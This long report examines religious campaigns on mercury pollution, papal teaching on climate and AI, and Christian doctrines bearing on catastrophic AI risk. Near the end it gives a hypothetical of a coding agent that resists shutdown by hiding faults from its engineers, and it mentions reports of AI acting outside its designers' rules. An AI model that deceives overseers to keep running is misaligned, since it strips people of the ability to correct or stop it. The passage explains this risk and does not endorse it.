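The best evidence that the mercury campaign mattered is a Senate vote on June 20, 2012. James Inhofe's resolution to block the rule failed 53 to 46 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Senate Supports Clean Air Measure*). Coal Age lists five Republicans who voted against it, including Lamar Alexander, whom Bianchi had named on Tennessee television. If all five had voted for it, the resolution would have passed the Senate 51 to 48, although the White House had threatened a veto.

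Alexander gave a different reason for his vote. ExchangeMonitor (2014) quotes an article in which he called the rule "pro-coal," because pollution controls would guarantee coal a future. He was also drafting a bill to give utilities six years to comply instead of three. He may have had other reasons, but he didn't mention the unborn in the article. *Christian Environmental Group Calls EPA Mercury Rule a Pro-Life Issue* (Harger, 2011) reports that the campaigners also ran radio spots urging Michigan's senators, Carl Levin and Debbie Stabenow, to back the rule. Both were Democrats, and neither was among the five who crossed party lines to vote for Inhofe's resolution.

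The targeted House members did not change their positions. Five months after the ads ran in their districts, Whitfield called the benefit of the mercury cuts nonexistent. Barton mentioned his 96 percent anti-abortion voting record, expressed great respect for Hescox's beliefs, and asked Goodman to confirm that the rule would do nothing measurable for the unborn.

Later efforts met the same resistance. In 2019 the Network collected more than 145,000 comments against the Trump administration's plan to withdraw the legal finding behind the rule, over 94,000 of them from states that had voted for Trump. The EPA withdrew the finding in 2020 anyway. A later administration tightened the rule in 2024, and the EPA repealed those changes in February 2026, citing $670 million in savings (EPA, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 2026). Jessica Moerman, who now leads the Network,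 said she was "deeply dismayed" and again cited the danger to the unborn (PA Environment Daily, 2026).

The original limits survived the 2026 repeal, which returns plants to the 2012 standards, according to The National Law Review's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026). The utilities' own interest in keeping the rule probably protected the limits better than petitions did. According to Hescox's 2020 testimony, 99.9 percent of utilities had installed the equipment by then, and their trade association opposed reopening the rule because its members might not recover what they had spent.

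Hescox also told the subcommittee that the number of children born with mercury levels above the federal limit had fallen by half. But the studies he cited, there and in earlier testimony, date from 2010 and 2013, before most plants had to comply, so they cannot show that the rule was responsible. His emissions figure, an 85 percent drop in mercury from power plants, is better evidence, though some coal plants had closed for other reasons.

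There is little evidence about public opinion. In an article reposted by Lethal Heating (2017), Hescox claimed that "97 to 98 percent of people get it" when he talks about creation care in pro-life terms, but he cited no study. Nautilus' *How to Get Evangelicals to Care About Climate Change* draws on more than 300 interviews and finds that evangelicals care more about the environment when they can see its connection to human health. One youth minister said that a human life is worth more than a whale's. The interviews support the general idea behind the campaign, but they can't show that a pro-life message changes anyone's mind. *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 American adults, found no gain from matching climate messages to people's moral values.

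Thirteen years after the first advertisements, Inside Climate News still described pro-life environmentalism as a small niche. The Network's own youth organization, Young Evangelicals for Climate Action, leaves abortion out of its work.

### Children and chatbots

Religious campaigners on AI have mostly talked about children who are already born. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming romantically obsessed with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, and testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot, who has taught courses on the dangers of AI companions, offered her counsel, according to Chow.

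The mercury campaign never had a messenger like Garcia, because no parent could show that a particular power plant had lowered their child's IQ by three points. Garcia can name her son and describe what happened to him. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a company can dispute how much its chatbot contributed, but people can understand the accusation without knowing any toxicology. The case also meets the joint statement's first test, because a child died.

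Churches took up the issue quickly. Chow reports that a coalition including the National Association of Evangelicals urged the House to rein in AI chatbots. Michael Grayston, a pastor near Austin, led a church discussion about teenagers who confide in AI companions. He fears they will become increasingly isolated because a chatbot is easier to talk to than a friend.

In October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill with Democratic support that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. A working group of religious and policy figures helped write the final text. The bill was still before Congress at the end of 2025. Campaigners got further through the four stages of mobilization than the Evangelical Climate Initiative did, because they attached a religious concern to a specific demand and found a conservative Republican to sponsor it.

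But the demand concerns everyday AI harms, and child-safety laws do not automatically help campaigners against catastrophic AI risk. A company can keep children away from its chatbots and still train more dangerous systems. The clean-electricity petition would have helped climate campaigners because a wind farm built to protect babies also cuts carbon.

### The unborn and people who are never conceived

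The mercury campaigners never had to ask whether extinction would wrong the unborn, and the Christian leaders Chow interviewed speak about families, work and living children. The analysis that follows is therefore this report's own and not any campaigner's.

The simplest pro-life argument about AI risk is that an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill every unborn child. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at any moment roughly 100 million children who would otherwise reach birth are in the womb. Such a catastrophe would easily pass the joint statement's first test. It would fail the second if the AI had escaped its makers' control by accident, but a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using AI would pass both.

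A harder argument concerns the generations who would otherwise come later. It is a different kind of argument from the one about mercury, though both are about protecting people who are not yet born.

A fetus exposed to mercury already exists. If she loses three IQ points, she is worse off than she would have been, and she could complain about it when she grows up. A girl who will be conceived in 2030 could make the same complaint if her mother eats fish from a lake that somebody is polluting now. The pollution would harm her even though she doesn't exist yet.

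If everyone dies in 2035, the people who would have been born in 2100 will never be conceived. Nobody is worse off for never being conceived, because no such person exists. A duty not to injure people therefore does not by itself imply a duty to bring people into existence.

Ordinary moral beliefs support this distinction. A couple who stop at two children do not wrong the third child they might have had. If failing to conceive someone injured that person, celibacy would be a serious wrong, yet Catholics honor priests and nuns who choose to have no children.

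Christians have beliefs that might close the gap. One is that procreation is good in itself. In Genesis, God tells human beings to be fruitful and multiply. If this is a command to humanity as a whole, individuals such as nuns can remain childless without breaking it, but extinction would leave nobody to obey it. The duty would be owed to God, so extinction could violate it without wronging people who were never conceived. This premise fits a pro-life audience well. The Cornwall Alliance already reads Genesis as a call to multiply, and Beisner's charge that environmentalists want fewer people could hardly apply to a campaign to prevent human extinction.

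Another argument rests on the continuity of the human family. Biblical promises often extend to a person's descendants, and in the psalms parents are to teach their children so that those children can teach their own. On this view, the family stretches across generations, and whoever ends it destroys something that already exists. Many people without religious beliefs feel similarly about the loss of a language or a village.

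Psalm 139, in which God knits the psalmist together in the womb, is of limited use. Shimkus and Hescox both quoted it, on opposite sides of the mercury dispute, and it describes a child who has already been conceived. A preacher could say that God also knows everyone who might ever be conceived, but that would seem to imply that every childless couple is turning such people away, which few Christians believe.

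Killing 8 billion living people is wrong on any Christian view, so a preacher can oppose it without mentioning later generations. Those generations matter when people must decide how much to give up for a small reduction in the risk. A year's delay in AI looked like a mistake when 5 million children would die because of it and it would save only 800,000 people on average. But if ten more generations of 8 billion people would otherwise follow, counting them at the same hundredth of a percentage point adds another 8 million lives, and the delay no longer looks like a mistake. A Christian who accepts one of these premises would still have to decide whether a life that never begins should count as much as a sick child's, and most pastors would probably say that it shouldn't.

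Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human limits, offers another way to connect AI with the unborn, though only by association. Some wealthy technology investors also fund companies that screen embryos for desired traits, which often means discarding the others. An anti-abortion Christian who learned this might well distrust the same people's plans for AI. But investors who are wrong about embryos can still be careful about AI, and a campaign that relied on the connection would give people a reason to dislike the companies without telling them anything about the dangers of AI.

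### Whether child safety leads on to catastrophic risk

Parents who worry about chatbots might come to worry about AI in general, but they might also help pass a law on chatbots and feel that the job is done.

The mercury campaign is a partial precedent. The Network moved from mercury to clean electricity and then to methane, a greenhouse gas. Judging by polls, evangelicals as a whole did not follow, since the share who blame human activity for warming has not risen. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people who signed for the mercury or clean electricity campaigns later changed their minds about the climate.

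There are a few hints that concern about AI's harm to children can spread to its other risks. Baggot sees good uses for AI and advises a Catholic chatbot company, but he told Chow that he had become disenchanted with the industry's rush to build regardless of the risks, particularly to children. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, said that outspoken faith leaders had helped its mission because some members of Congress are guided by their faith. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to override state AI laws. A broad override could remove state rules for the most powerful systems along with state protections for children, so people who care only about children have a reason to defend both. But an alliance formed over one bill may not last beyond it, and none of this shows a churchgoer who worried about chatbots coming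 to worry about extinction. Researchers could test for that shift by tracking how many people who sign petitions about chatbots later sign one about superintelligence.

Alexander's vote is a reason to worry about the other possibility. He backed the mercury rule because cleaner plants would keep coal in business, the opposite of what climate campaigners want. A law that made chatbots safe for children could likewise make parents more comfortable with AI companies and leave those companies freer to build their next systems.

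## Papal teaching on climate and on AI

Unlike evangelical campaigners, who had to win an audience for each argument, a pope already has one. Pope Francis addressed more than a billion Catholics on climate change in June 2015 with *Laudato Si'*, and Leo XIV did the same on AI in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). Researchers have shown where the first encyclical's message did and did not reach American Catholics, which gives some idea of what to expect from the second.

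### How an encyclical reaches a voter

Few churchgoing Catholics read encyclicals. A Catholic in Ohio will usually hear about one in either of two ways, the first of which is through the church. The local bishop explains the encyclical in the diocesan newspaper, priests discuss it in their homilies, parishioners accept some of what they hear, and a few of them raise it with a legislator or consider it when they vote. Catholic schools, hospitals and charities also pass the teaching on. The Vatican depends on this network because, as Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* points out, it cannot regulate AI or write safety standards itself.

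The second way is through the news, which is faster and reaches Catholics who rarely go to Mass. But television coverage of an encyclical also includes the pope's critics, while a homily usually comes without a rebuttal.

An encyclical's influence shrinks at each step between the pope and political action. If half the bishops write about it, half of their priests preach on it and half of the listeners find it convincing, only one parishioner in eight has been persuaded, and those parishioners must still decide to act, for example by calling a senator.

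### Measuring the "Francis effect"

Pope Francis gave climate campaigners a clear text to cite in *Laudato Si'*. He attributed most of the recent warming mainly to human activity (paragraph 23) and wrote that the world must replace fossil fuels, especially coal, "without delay" (paragraph 165). But the encyclical did not help supporters of cap and trade, because he warned that buying and selling carbon credits could become a new form of speculation (paragraph 171).

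The most encouraging evidence comes from George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015), a study led by Edward Maibach with colleagues there and at Yale. They surveyed the same American adults (905 of them, according to Commonweal) in spring 2015, before the encyclical, and again in early October, after Francis had visited the United States. Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reports that the share who said global warming is happening rose from 62 to 66 percent among all Americans and from 64 to 74 percent among Catholics. The share of Catholics who were certain of it rose from 31 to 44 percent, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015).

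The study had no control group, and other news that summer could have changed people's minds. Comparing Catholics with everyone else helps with this. If about a fifth of the panel was Catholic, as in the country as a whole, then non-Catholics rose by about 2.5 points. Catholics rose by about 7.5 points more, and the pope is the obvious explanation. But a fifth of 905 is about 180 people, so the Catholic shift amounts to about 18 of them, and the true shift could easily be much smaller.

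Catholics themselves reported a more modest influence. Six percent told the researchers that the pope's views had influenced theirs a lot, another 6 percent said "some" and 23 percent said "a little." In a separate survey, Brookings found that 15 percent of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced that warming is happening and that "we should act."

Li, Hilgard, Scheufele and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, reached a gloomier conclusion. The University of Pennsylvania team used 1,381 telephone interviews from the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 from two weeks after it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives.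 Conservative Catholics also gave the pope less credibility on the subject. The researchers suggest that these Catholics felt pulled between their church and their party, and resolved the conflict by deciding that the pope was no authority on the climate.

This does not prove that the encyclical hardened anyone's views, because people who follow politics closely are more likely both to have heard of an encyclical and to hold strong partisan opinions already. Catholics were also divided by party before the release, when 62 percent of Catholic Democrats and 24 percent of Catholic Republicans accepted that humans were changing the climate, according to The Hill's *Pope’s climate message failed to sway Catholic conservatives*.

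The two studies can be reconciled, because average belief can rise while the parties move apart. In a parish of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, for example, 31 Democrats and 12 Republicans might accept human-caused warming, roughly the proportions before the encyclical. If ten more Democrats accepted it and two Republicans stopped, the total would rise from 43 to 51 while the gap between the parties would grow from 19 people to 31. The Pennsylvania interviews also took place while commentators were still arguing over the encyclical. Conservative leaders criticized Francis in public, which they had rarely done to a pope, and right-leaning pundits questioned his competence to speak about science. By October, Catholics had seen days of mostly warm coverage of his American visit.

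An experiment the following year suggests that Republicans could be receptive to Francis. Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues surveyed 1,212 American adults in May 2016 and showed half of them a photo of the pope before asking about climate change. Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict* reports that the photo made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see the issue in moral terms. Because the researchers chose at random who saw the photo, the experiment is stronger evidence of the pope's influence than either survey. But they measured people's thinking over only a few minutes, with no exposure to opposing commentary, and did not measure whether anyone came to support a law.

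Trust in the pope seems to have mattered a great deal. According to Climate Access' *The Francis Effect*, 62 percent of Americans trusted him as a source on global warming, a very high figure for someone with no scientific standing on the climate. A second Pennsylvania team, led by Asheley Landrum, found that people accepted or rejected the encyclical's claims according to how credible they thought Francis was, which depended largely on their ideology. One exception, noted in a release by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), is that non-Catholics who had heard of the encyclical found Francis more credible on harm to the poor and were more willing to accept that climate change causes it. Evangelical campaigners had been making that argument for a decade, and it seems to have become somewhat more persuasive when a famous person made it.

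### Bishops who wrote about other things

In the George Mason survey, 56 percent of Catholics had heard about Francis's views on the climate through the media, but only 18 percent had heard anyone discuss them in church at least a little.

Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke (2021), in *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change*, traced part of the problem to the bishops. They collected 12,077 bishops' columns from the official newspapers and websites of 171 of the 178 American dioceses, published between June 2014 and June 2019. Only 93 of the columns, fewer than 1 in 100, mentioned climate change, and only 56 described it as real or happening now. A Catholic who read every column by the local bishop over those five years would have read about 70 on average, with at best a roughly 50% chance that at least one mentioned climate change.

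Some bishops may have promoted the encyclical outside their columns, such as in homilies. But a column is among the easiest ways for a bishop to promote a papal document, because it needs no budget or committee and he already has to choose a topic for it.

The silence is odd because the bishops had spoken about the climate as a national body long before Francis did. Their conference published a statement on it in 2001 and sent John Carr to testify before the Senate in 2007. But national policy staff did much of that work, and none of it required an individual bishop to raise the subject with his diocese's donors. In the clergy survey that Syropoulos and Sparkman analyzed, 94 percent of Catholic leaders accepted that humans have at least some role in warming, so outright disbelief was not the main reason for silence in this wider group.

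Parishes seem to have raised the environment somewhat more than the columns suggest. In Alper's 2026 survey, 28 percent of Catholics who attend Mass at least monthly had recently heard clergy mention it, about twice the share among white evangelicals. Nearly three-quarters of these Catholics had not, though a pope had devoted an encyclical to the subject eleven years earlier.

### What Leo wrote about AI

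Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial capitalism and the condition of workers. He presented the new encyclical himself ten days later. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes it as an 82-page document mainly about AI, autonomous weapons, labor, human dignity and the power of a few corporations.

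Leo warns of the damage that losing work to AI could do, and he recommends retraining, new kinds of taxation and wider sharing of the wealth. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticizes him for giving no specifics and argues that retraining might cope with a few closed factories but not with unemployment on the scale AI companies hope to cause. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, objects that Leo never seriously asks whether society should still revolve around wage labor once machines can do the work. Many Catholics would answer that work has value beyond the wage, as the evangelicals Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore also told President Trump.

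Leo rejects letting machines decide whom to kill, as part of what The Philadelphia Inquirer calls a resounding defense of pacifism. His call for "disarming" AI covers both weapons and other decisions about people's lives and freedom, which he wants human beings to oversee and answer for.

The pope's criticism of concentrated power comes closest to the concerns of people who want to slow AI down. He condemns a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance, and objects that a handful of private companies are making decisions for everyone else. Campaigners could quote that line to congregations as it stands. People who fear a loss of control blame the same race, because a company afraid of falling behind has less time to check whether its systems are safe.

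But Leo does not mention superintelligence, the possibility that AI could escape human control and kill people on a large scale, or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Transformer says he concentrates on issues like biased algorithms, water use and control over data, and compares the result to an AI ethics paper from 2022. Haggstrom considers the failure to discuss extinction a worse flaw than the treatment of work, though he adds that this omission is common in writing on AI ethics.

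Leo may have had good reasons. Catholics have long thought about wages and war, while AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A pope who expects people to read an encyclical for a century will be wary of predictions. One of Transformer's readers replied that warnings many people find exaggerated could backfire. That worry is fair for a whole encyclical on extinction, but much less so for a paragraph or two.

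A few paragraphs in an encyclical can be enough to draw attention to an issue. *Laudato Si'* has 246 paragraphs, and Francis devoted only four of them, 23 to 26, to the climate as such, though he returned to it elsewhere. Most people still know it simply as the "global warming" encyclical, as Bishop Robert Barron laments. Reporters, bishops and priests could find the passage and build on it, but Leo gave them nothing comparable on catastrophic AI risk.

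### Warnings outside the encyclical

Vatican officials had gone further sixteen months earlier, in January 2025, when two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. Francis had commissioned the note, according to P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 101, *Antiqua et Nova* reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity, and it calls for serious attention to the danger. The passage is part of a discussion of warfare, so it concerns weapons that grow too powerful, not a system that deceives its makers and escapes their control.

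In September 2025 a group that included AI researchers appealed to Leo for red lines on AI, including a ban on superintelligence. He or his advisers therefore knew that experts wanted him to address superintelligence, but the encyclical he published eight months later does not use the word.

Pope Leo has talked about the danger several times since then. *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that he had raised the idea of a pause long before the industry's alarm that September. On September 28, a journalist on the papal plane asked whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity. He said he was not "in panic mode" and could sleep at night, according to *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026). He added that the experts' concerns "should be taken seriously" and were not "fake news." *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about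 an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we can't just sit back."

| Date | Statement | Standing in the church | On catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Note from two Vatican departments | Mentions "existential risk" in a passage on war |
| September 2025 | Appeal to Leo | None | Asks for a ban on superintelligence |
| May 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Encyclical | No discussion of superintelligence or extinction |
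| September 2026 | Leo's answer on the papal plane | Informal remark | Experts' concerns "should be taken seriously" |
| October 2026 | Leo's message on autonomous weapons | Public appeal | Prefers a reliable system to a powerful one that people cannot control |

The least authoritative statements are the most direct about catastrophe. "*Magnifica Humanitas*: A comprehensive reading" explains that *Antiqua et Nova* laid the ethical groundwork, whereas an encyclical carries the full weight of the church's social teaching. Catholics owe religious assent to what a pope teaches in an encyclical, but not to an answer he gives a reporter on a plane.

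Yet a single answer from the pope put the end of the world into headlines, which 82 pages had not done. Readers' impressions of that answer depended on the outlet. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) presented it as a clash with the president. The Catholic Standard, the newspaper of the Archdiocese of Washington, ran Mares's report under a headline about the pope not losing sleep. Both headlines are accurate, but a Catholic who saw only the second could easily have concluded that there was little to worry about.

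### The first six months

Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. VKTR quotes Olah saying that "the Church’s voice is especially needed" on lost jobs, human flourishing and increasingly autonomous systems. His presence did for Leo some of what John Houghton had done for evangelicals, since it showed that someone who builds the technology thought the church had a reason to be concerned. Unlike Houghton, though, Olah works in the industry whose risks he was discussing. According to The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026), Anthropic was also fighting the Trump administration in court at the time over the company's refusal to give the military unrestricted use of its AI, so a Republican who wanted to dismiss the encyclical could point to Olah's involvement.

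Few prominent conservatives seem to have tried. Barron, whom many conservative Catholics follow, praised the encyclical on Fox News as an "extraordinary text," a much friendlier reception than *Laudato Si'* got from the American right. Although he admired what Leo had written about AI, his main point was that readers should not reduce the text to "the AI encyclical," which is awkward for AI campaigners.

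A Vatican department also published a kit to help parishes teach the encyclical, according to Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*. The Laudato Si’ Action Platform, the network that grew up around the earlier encyclical, shared a summary the same day in *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). It is unclear from these publications whether any priest has used the kit.

American bishops began addressing AI before Leo did. In June 2025 the chairs of six committees of their conference sent Congress a letter of principles on AI, covering subjects such as work, the family, the poor and war. The bishops formed a task force in September 2026.

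Leo has also taken his concerns directly to politicians. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in August he told a gathering of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" and that it threatened the family. These are mostly everyday AI harms. He made his most specific demand on October 30, when he urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes him as preferring a reliable system to one that is "exceptionally powerful but whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled." That wording would fit an argument about superintelligence well, though Leo used it to argue for human control over decisions about life and the use of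 force.

Three weeks later the governments agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The head of the United Nations and the president of the Red Cross had been asking for the same thing for three years, so the pope's influence is hard to judge.

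More had followed *Laudato Si'* by this point after its publication than has followed *Magnifica Humanitas*. Within five months, Maibach's team had interviewed the same people twice and reported a shift among Catholics. Within six, governments had adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change, which Francis had publicly urged them to reach, though they had been negotiating it for years. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after survey of Catholics for *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Pew Research Center's national figures on concern about AI are only a rough substitute, and they barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, a few weeks after the encyclical. Leo cannot have changed national opinion much by then, but he might have changed Catholic opinion by several points without a visible effect on the national figures.

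### Whether Leo can do better than Francis

Leo is the first pope from the United States. He can answer an American president in English on the evening news, and Americans will find it harder to dismiss him as a foreigner who does not understand their economy. But nationality was only a small part of Francis's problem. Conservative Catholics discounted Francis because he contradicted their political allies, and Leo has now done that too. *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (Straits Times, 2026) describes his remarks on the plane as an apparent rebuke of Trump, who had spoken about fears of AI at the United Nations the week before. Being American may make Leo look even more like a participant in domestic politics when he disagrees with the president.

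The lack of a party divide among the public is a better reason for hope. In 2015, Catholic Democrats and Republicans were 38 points apart on whether humans were warming the planet. In 2025, Republicans and Democrats overall were only one point apart in their concern about AI. A Republican Catholic who read *Laudato Si'* had to choose between the pope and nearly everyone they voted with, while one who worries about AI can agree with Leo and with half of their own party. The conflict between church and party that Li and colleagues described should therefore be weaker, at least for now. Trump's remarks could change that. Party leaders often sway their voters, and his remarks concern catastrophe, on which most voters have probably not yet formed a firm opinion.

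The early work by American bishops is the weakest of the three reasons. They have a letter to Congress and a task force on AI, but they had a longer head start on climate. Their conference published its climate statement fourteen years before *Laudato Si'*, and most bishops still did not write about the subject for their own dioceses. The conference's work did not carry over to the dioceses, and the task force will not change that unless it gets individual bishops to speak to their own people. Someone could check by counting the bishops' columns on AI, as Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke did for climate, and would see the trend in less than five years.

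Bishops and priests may find AI easier to talk about than climate change, because it divides their parishioners less and parents will ask them about chatbots even if they don't preach about AI. But in the research on silent clergy, leaders kept quiet about climate change whether or not they thought their congregations disagreed with them politically, so a less partisan subject will not necessarily get them talking.

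When priests do talk about AI, they will probably work from the encyclical and the kit, and parishioners will hear about jobs, weapons, truth and the family. Leo has a decent chance of doing better there than Francis did, since he is telling worried people that they are right to worry. He is also asking them to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, but so far he has spoken about it mostly to journalists. Most priests would rather quote an encyclical, but one who wanted to preach on catastrophic risk would have to quote a press conference.

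## Beliefs about stewardship, human uniqueness, providence and the end times

People who hear a priest preach about AI already hold beliefs about God, humanity and the future, and those beliefs can make a warning sound like common sense or like a lack of faith. Four such beliefs mattered in the dispute over climate and are coming up again with AI: that people are stewards of the Earth, that only human beings bear God's image, that God governs history, and that history will end with Christ's return.

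Doctrine seems to matter most to people who do not accept that humans are causing climate change. *Divine attribution?* (Djupe and Burge 2022) analyzed a 2012 survey that asked 1,018 American adults whether the government should do more about climate change. Among people who did not think humans were causing it, evangelicals were 11 percentage points more likely than others to disagree completely. Among people who did think so, evangelicals answered like everyone else.

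People can also develop their theology in response to scientific findings. The Laudato Si' Research Institute's *Religion, Theology and Climate Change* surveyed and interviewed members of six British Christian organizations active on climate, and found that they had often learned the science first and then worked out a theology to fit it. These members were activists, unlike most churchgoers, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

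If the same holds for AI, doctrine may matter more than it did on climate. Experts agree less about catastrophic AI risk than they did about warming, and few churchgoers have a settled view of it, so many of them will probably rely on their beliefs about God.

### Stewardship and what there is to keep safe

Messages about stewardship make Christians more concerned about the climate, at least briefly. In national surveys, Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (*A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians*, 2019) found that Christians named "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. They then tested a stewardship message in an exploratory experiment and a preregistered replication, with 1,620 people in all. The message strengthened Christians' beliefs about climate change and the environment, apparently by leading them to see environmental protection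 as a moral and religious issue and to think that other Christians care about it.

Shin and Preston (2021), in *Green as the Gospel*, compared stewardship with dominion, the belief that God gave people the Earth to use for their own gain. They gave 588 people one of three articles, which used Bible passages to support stewardship, used them to support dominion, or discussed the popularity of baby names. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change*, people who read about stewardship saw climate change as more of a moral issue than those who read about names, believed in climate change more, and said they were more willing to change their own behavior. The dominion article did not cause a comparable drop in moral concern. In a separate experiment with 498 people, quotations from *Laudato Si'* also raised moral concern.

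Preston called this "a very hopeful result." It is fairly hopeful, but participants answered right after reading, and most believers already accept stewardship, so the messages probably did more to remind people of that belief than to teach it. PRRI's 2023 survey is open to a similar doubt. It asked half the respondents how important "respecting and taking care of the earth" was to them as a reason for protecting the environment, and asked the other half about "living up to our God-given role as stewards." Chouhoud reports in *Faith, Politics, and Environmental Stewardship* that the religious wording moved white evangelicals toward conservation. But they may have been rating only the importance of obeying God, which few evangelicals would call unimportant.

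Many Americans also hold these beliefs loosely. In the survey that Djupe and Burge used, interviewers read out a statement about dominion and one about stewardship and asked which came closer to the respondent's view. When interviewers read the dominion statement first, 21 percent chose it, compared with 55 percent when they read it second. The order mattered less among evangelicals, whose share choosing dominion rose from 28.5 to 38.4 percent. A preacher could evidently shift such beliefs, but a later speaker could shift them again.

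Firm believers in stewardship can disagree about what it requires. Reformed Journal's *Religion, the Climate Crisis, and Faith Formation* (2023) suggests that some Christians take it to mean "wise use." On that reading, a company that drills for oil carefully is a good steward.

It is less obvious what a steward should protect in the case of AI than in creation care. Christians believe that the Earth belongs to God, and Fortune (2022) reports that 74 percent of religiously affiliated Americans call it sacred. AI systems are made by people and owned by companies, and few people would call them sacred.

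One way to apply stewardship to AI is to say that people are stewards of their own talents, including the talent for making machines. This is good doctrine, but it leads to building AI well and using it for good purposes, so a company could adopt it without slowing down. A campaigner would do better to argue that stewardship of AI, like creation care, means protecting the creatures God put in human care. If AI could kill people on a vast scale, it threatens those creatures, and it doesn't matter that the threat is man-made, since carbon dioxide from power plants is too.

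The most distinctive answer is that people must remain the stewards. In April 2019, about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed a statement of principles on AI released by the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptist policy office. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), they denied that any technology should ever "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted solely to humanity. Loss of control over AI would do that. People who handed control to an AI they could never remove would have failed God as stewards, even if creation came to no harm.

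This argument turns belief in human dominion, which often hurt the climate cause, into a reason for caution about AI. It also applies if people passively cede control to machines and no one dies. Researchers could easily test it by adapting the experiments on stewardship and climate.

### Human uniqueness, idols and Babel

The belief that only human beings bear God's image did little to help climate campaigners because it sets people above the rest of creation. Some evangelicals also suspected environmentalists of worshipping nature. With AI, critics instead accuse the people building the technology of idolatry. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God," according to the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026). The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel warned in October 2026 that AI had revived an ancient urge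 "to play God," according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* also cautions against making AI a substitute for God.

The Tower of Babel is even more useful, because it is a story about technology. The builders have the skill to carry out their plan, but none of them asks whether they should. A churchgoer who has never heard of misalignment can follow a comparison between Babel and companies racing to build superintelligence. People did not burn coal to rival God, so climate campaigners had no story that fit their cause as well.

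Idolatry and Babel both have drawbacks as warnings about catastrophe, though. Idolatry is a fault in the worshipper, but an AI system could escape control even if everyone regarded it as only a tool. Biblical idols are also powerless. In Psalm 115 they have mouths but cannot speak and hands but cannot feel, so a listener might conclude that AI is a fraud rather than a danger. In the Babel story, God stops the project and the builders survive, which is why Mike Jackson could draw hope from it in Evangelicals Now.

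Belief in human uniqueness can also lead people to reject the warning. If a mind requires a soul, and only God gives souls, a machine can never really surpass a person. David Watts made a similar point when he called inevitable superintelligence a myth that comes from a materialist worldview.

The argument confuses worth with ability. The leaders who endorsed the 2019 statement denied that AI will ever have the same "worth, dignity, or value" as people, which is a claim about worth. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no dignity, and a Christian can accept that the same is true of a system that is better than anyone at hacking.

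A machine also doesn't need consciousness to harm people or resist its makers. Viruses have killed millions of people without having minds. Suppose engineers train an agent on coding tasks and reward it for each one it finishes. If they shut it down halfway through, it finishes fewer tasks, so training may favor behavior that keeps it running, such as concealing a fault that would make the engineers intervene. The agent could do this without fearing death, just as a chess program can defend its king without feeling pride.

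Samuel argues that AI cannot become conscious as humans are, but he also warns that technology may come to rule the people it was meant to serve. He connects reports of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules with the biblical account of human disobedience. That comparison is vivid but shaky, because disobedience in the Bible is a sin, and only a moral agent can sin. In the 2019 statement, evangelical leaders denied that technology is a moral agent. It would be more orthodox to look for the sin in AI's makers, who may be greedy, proud or afraid of losing to competitors. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the statement before publication, told Christianity Today that the statement was "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI.

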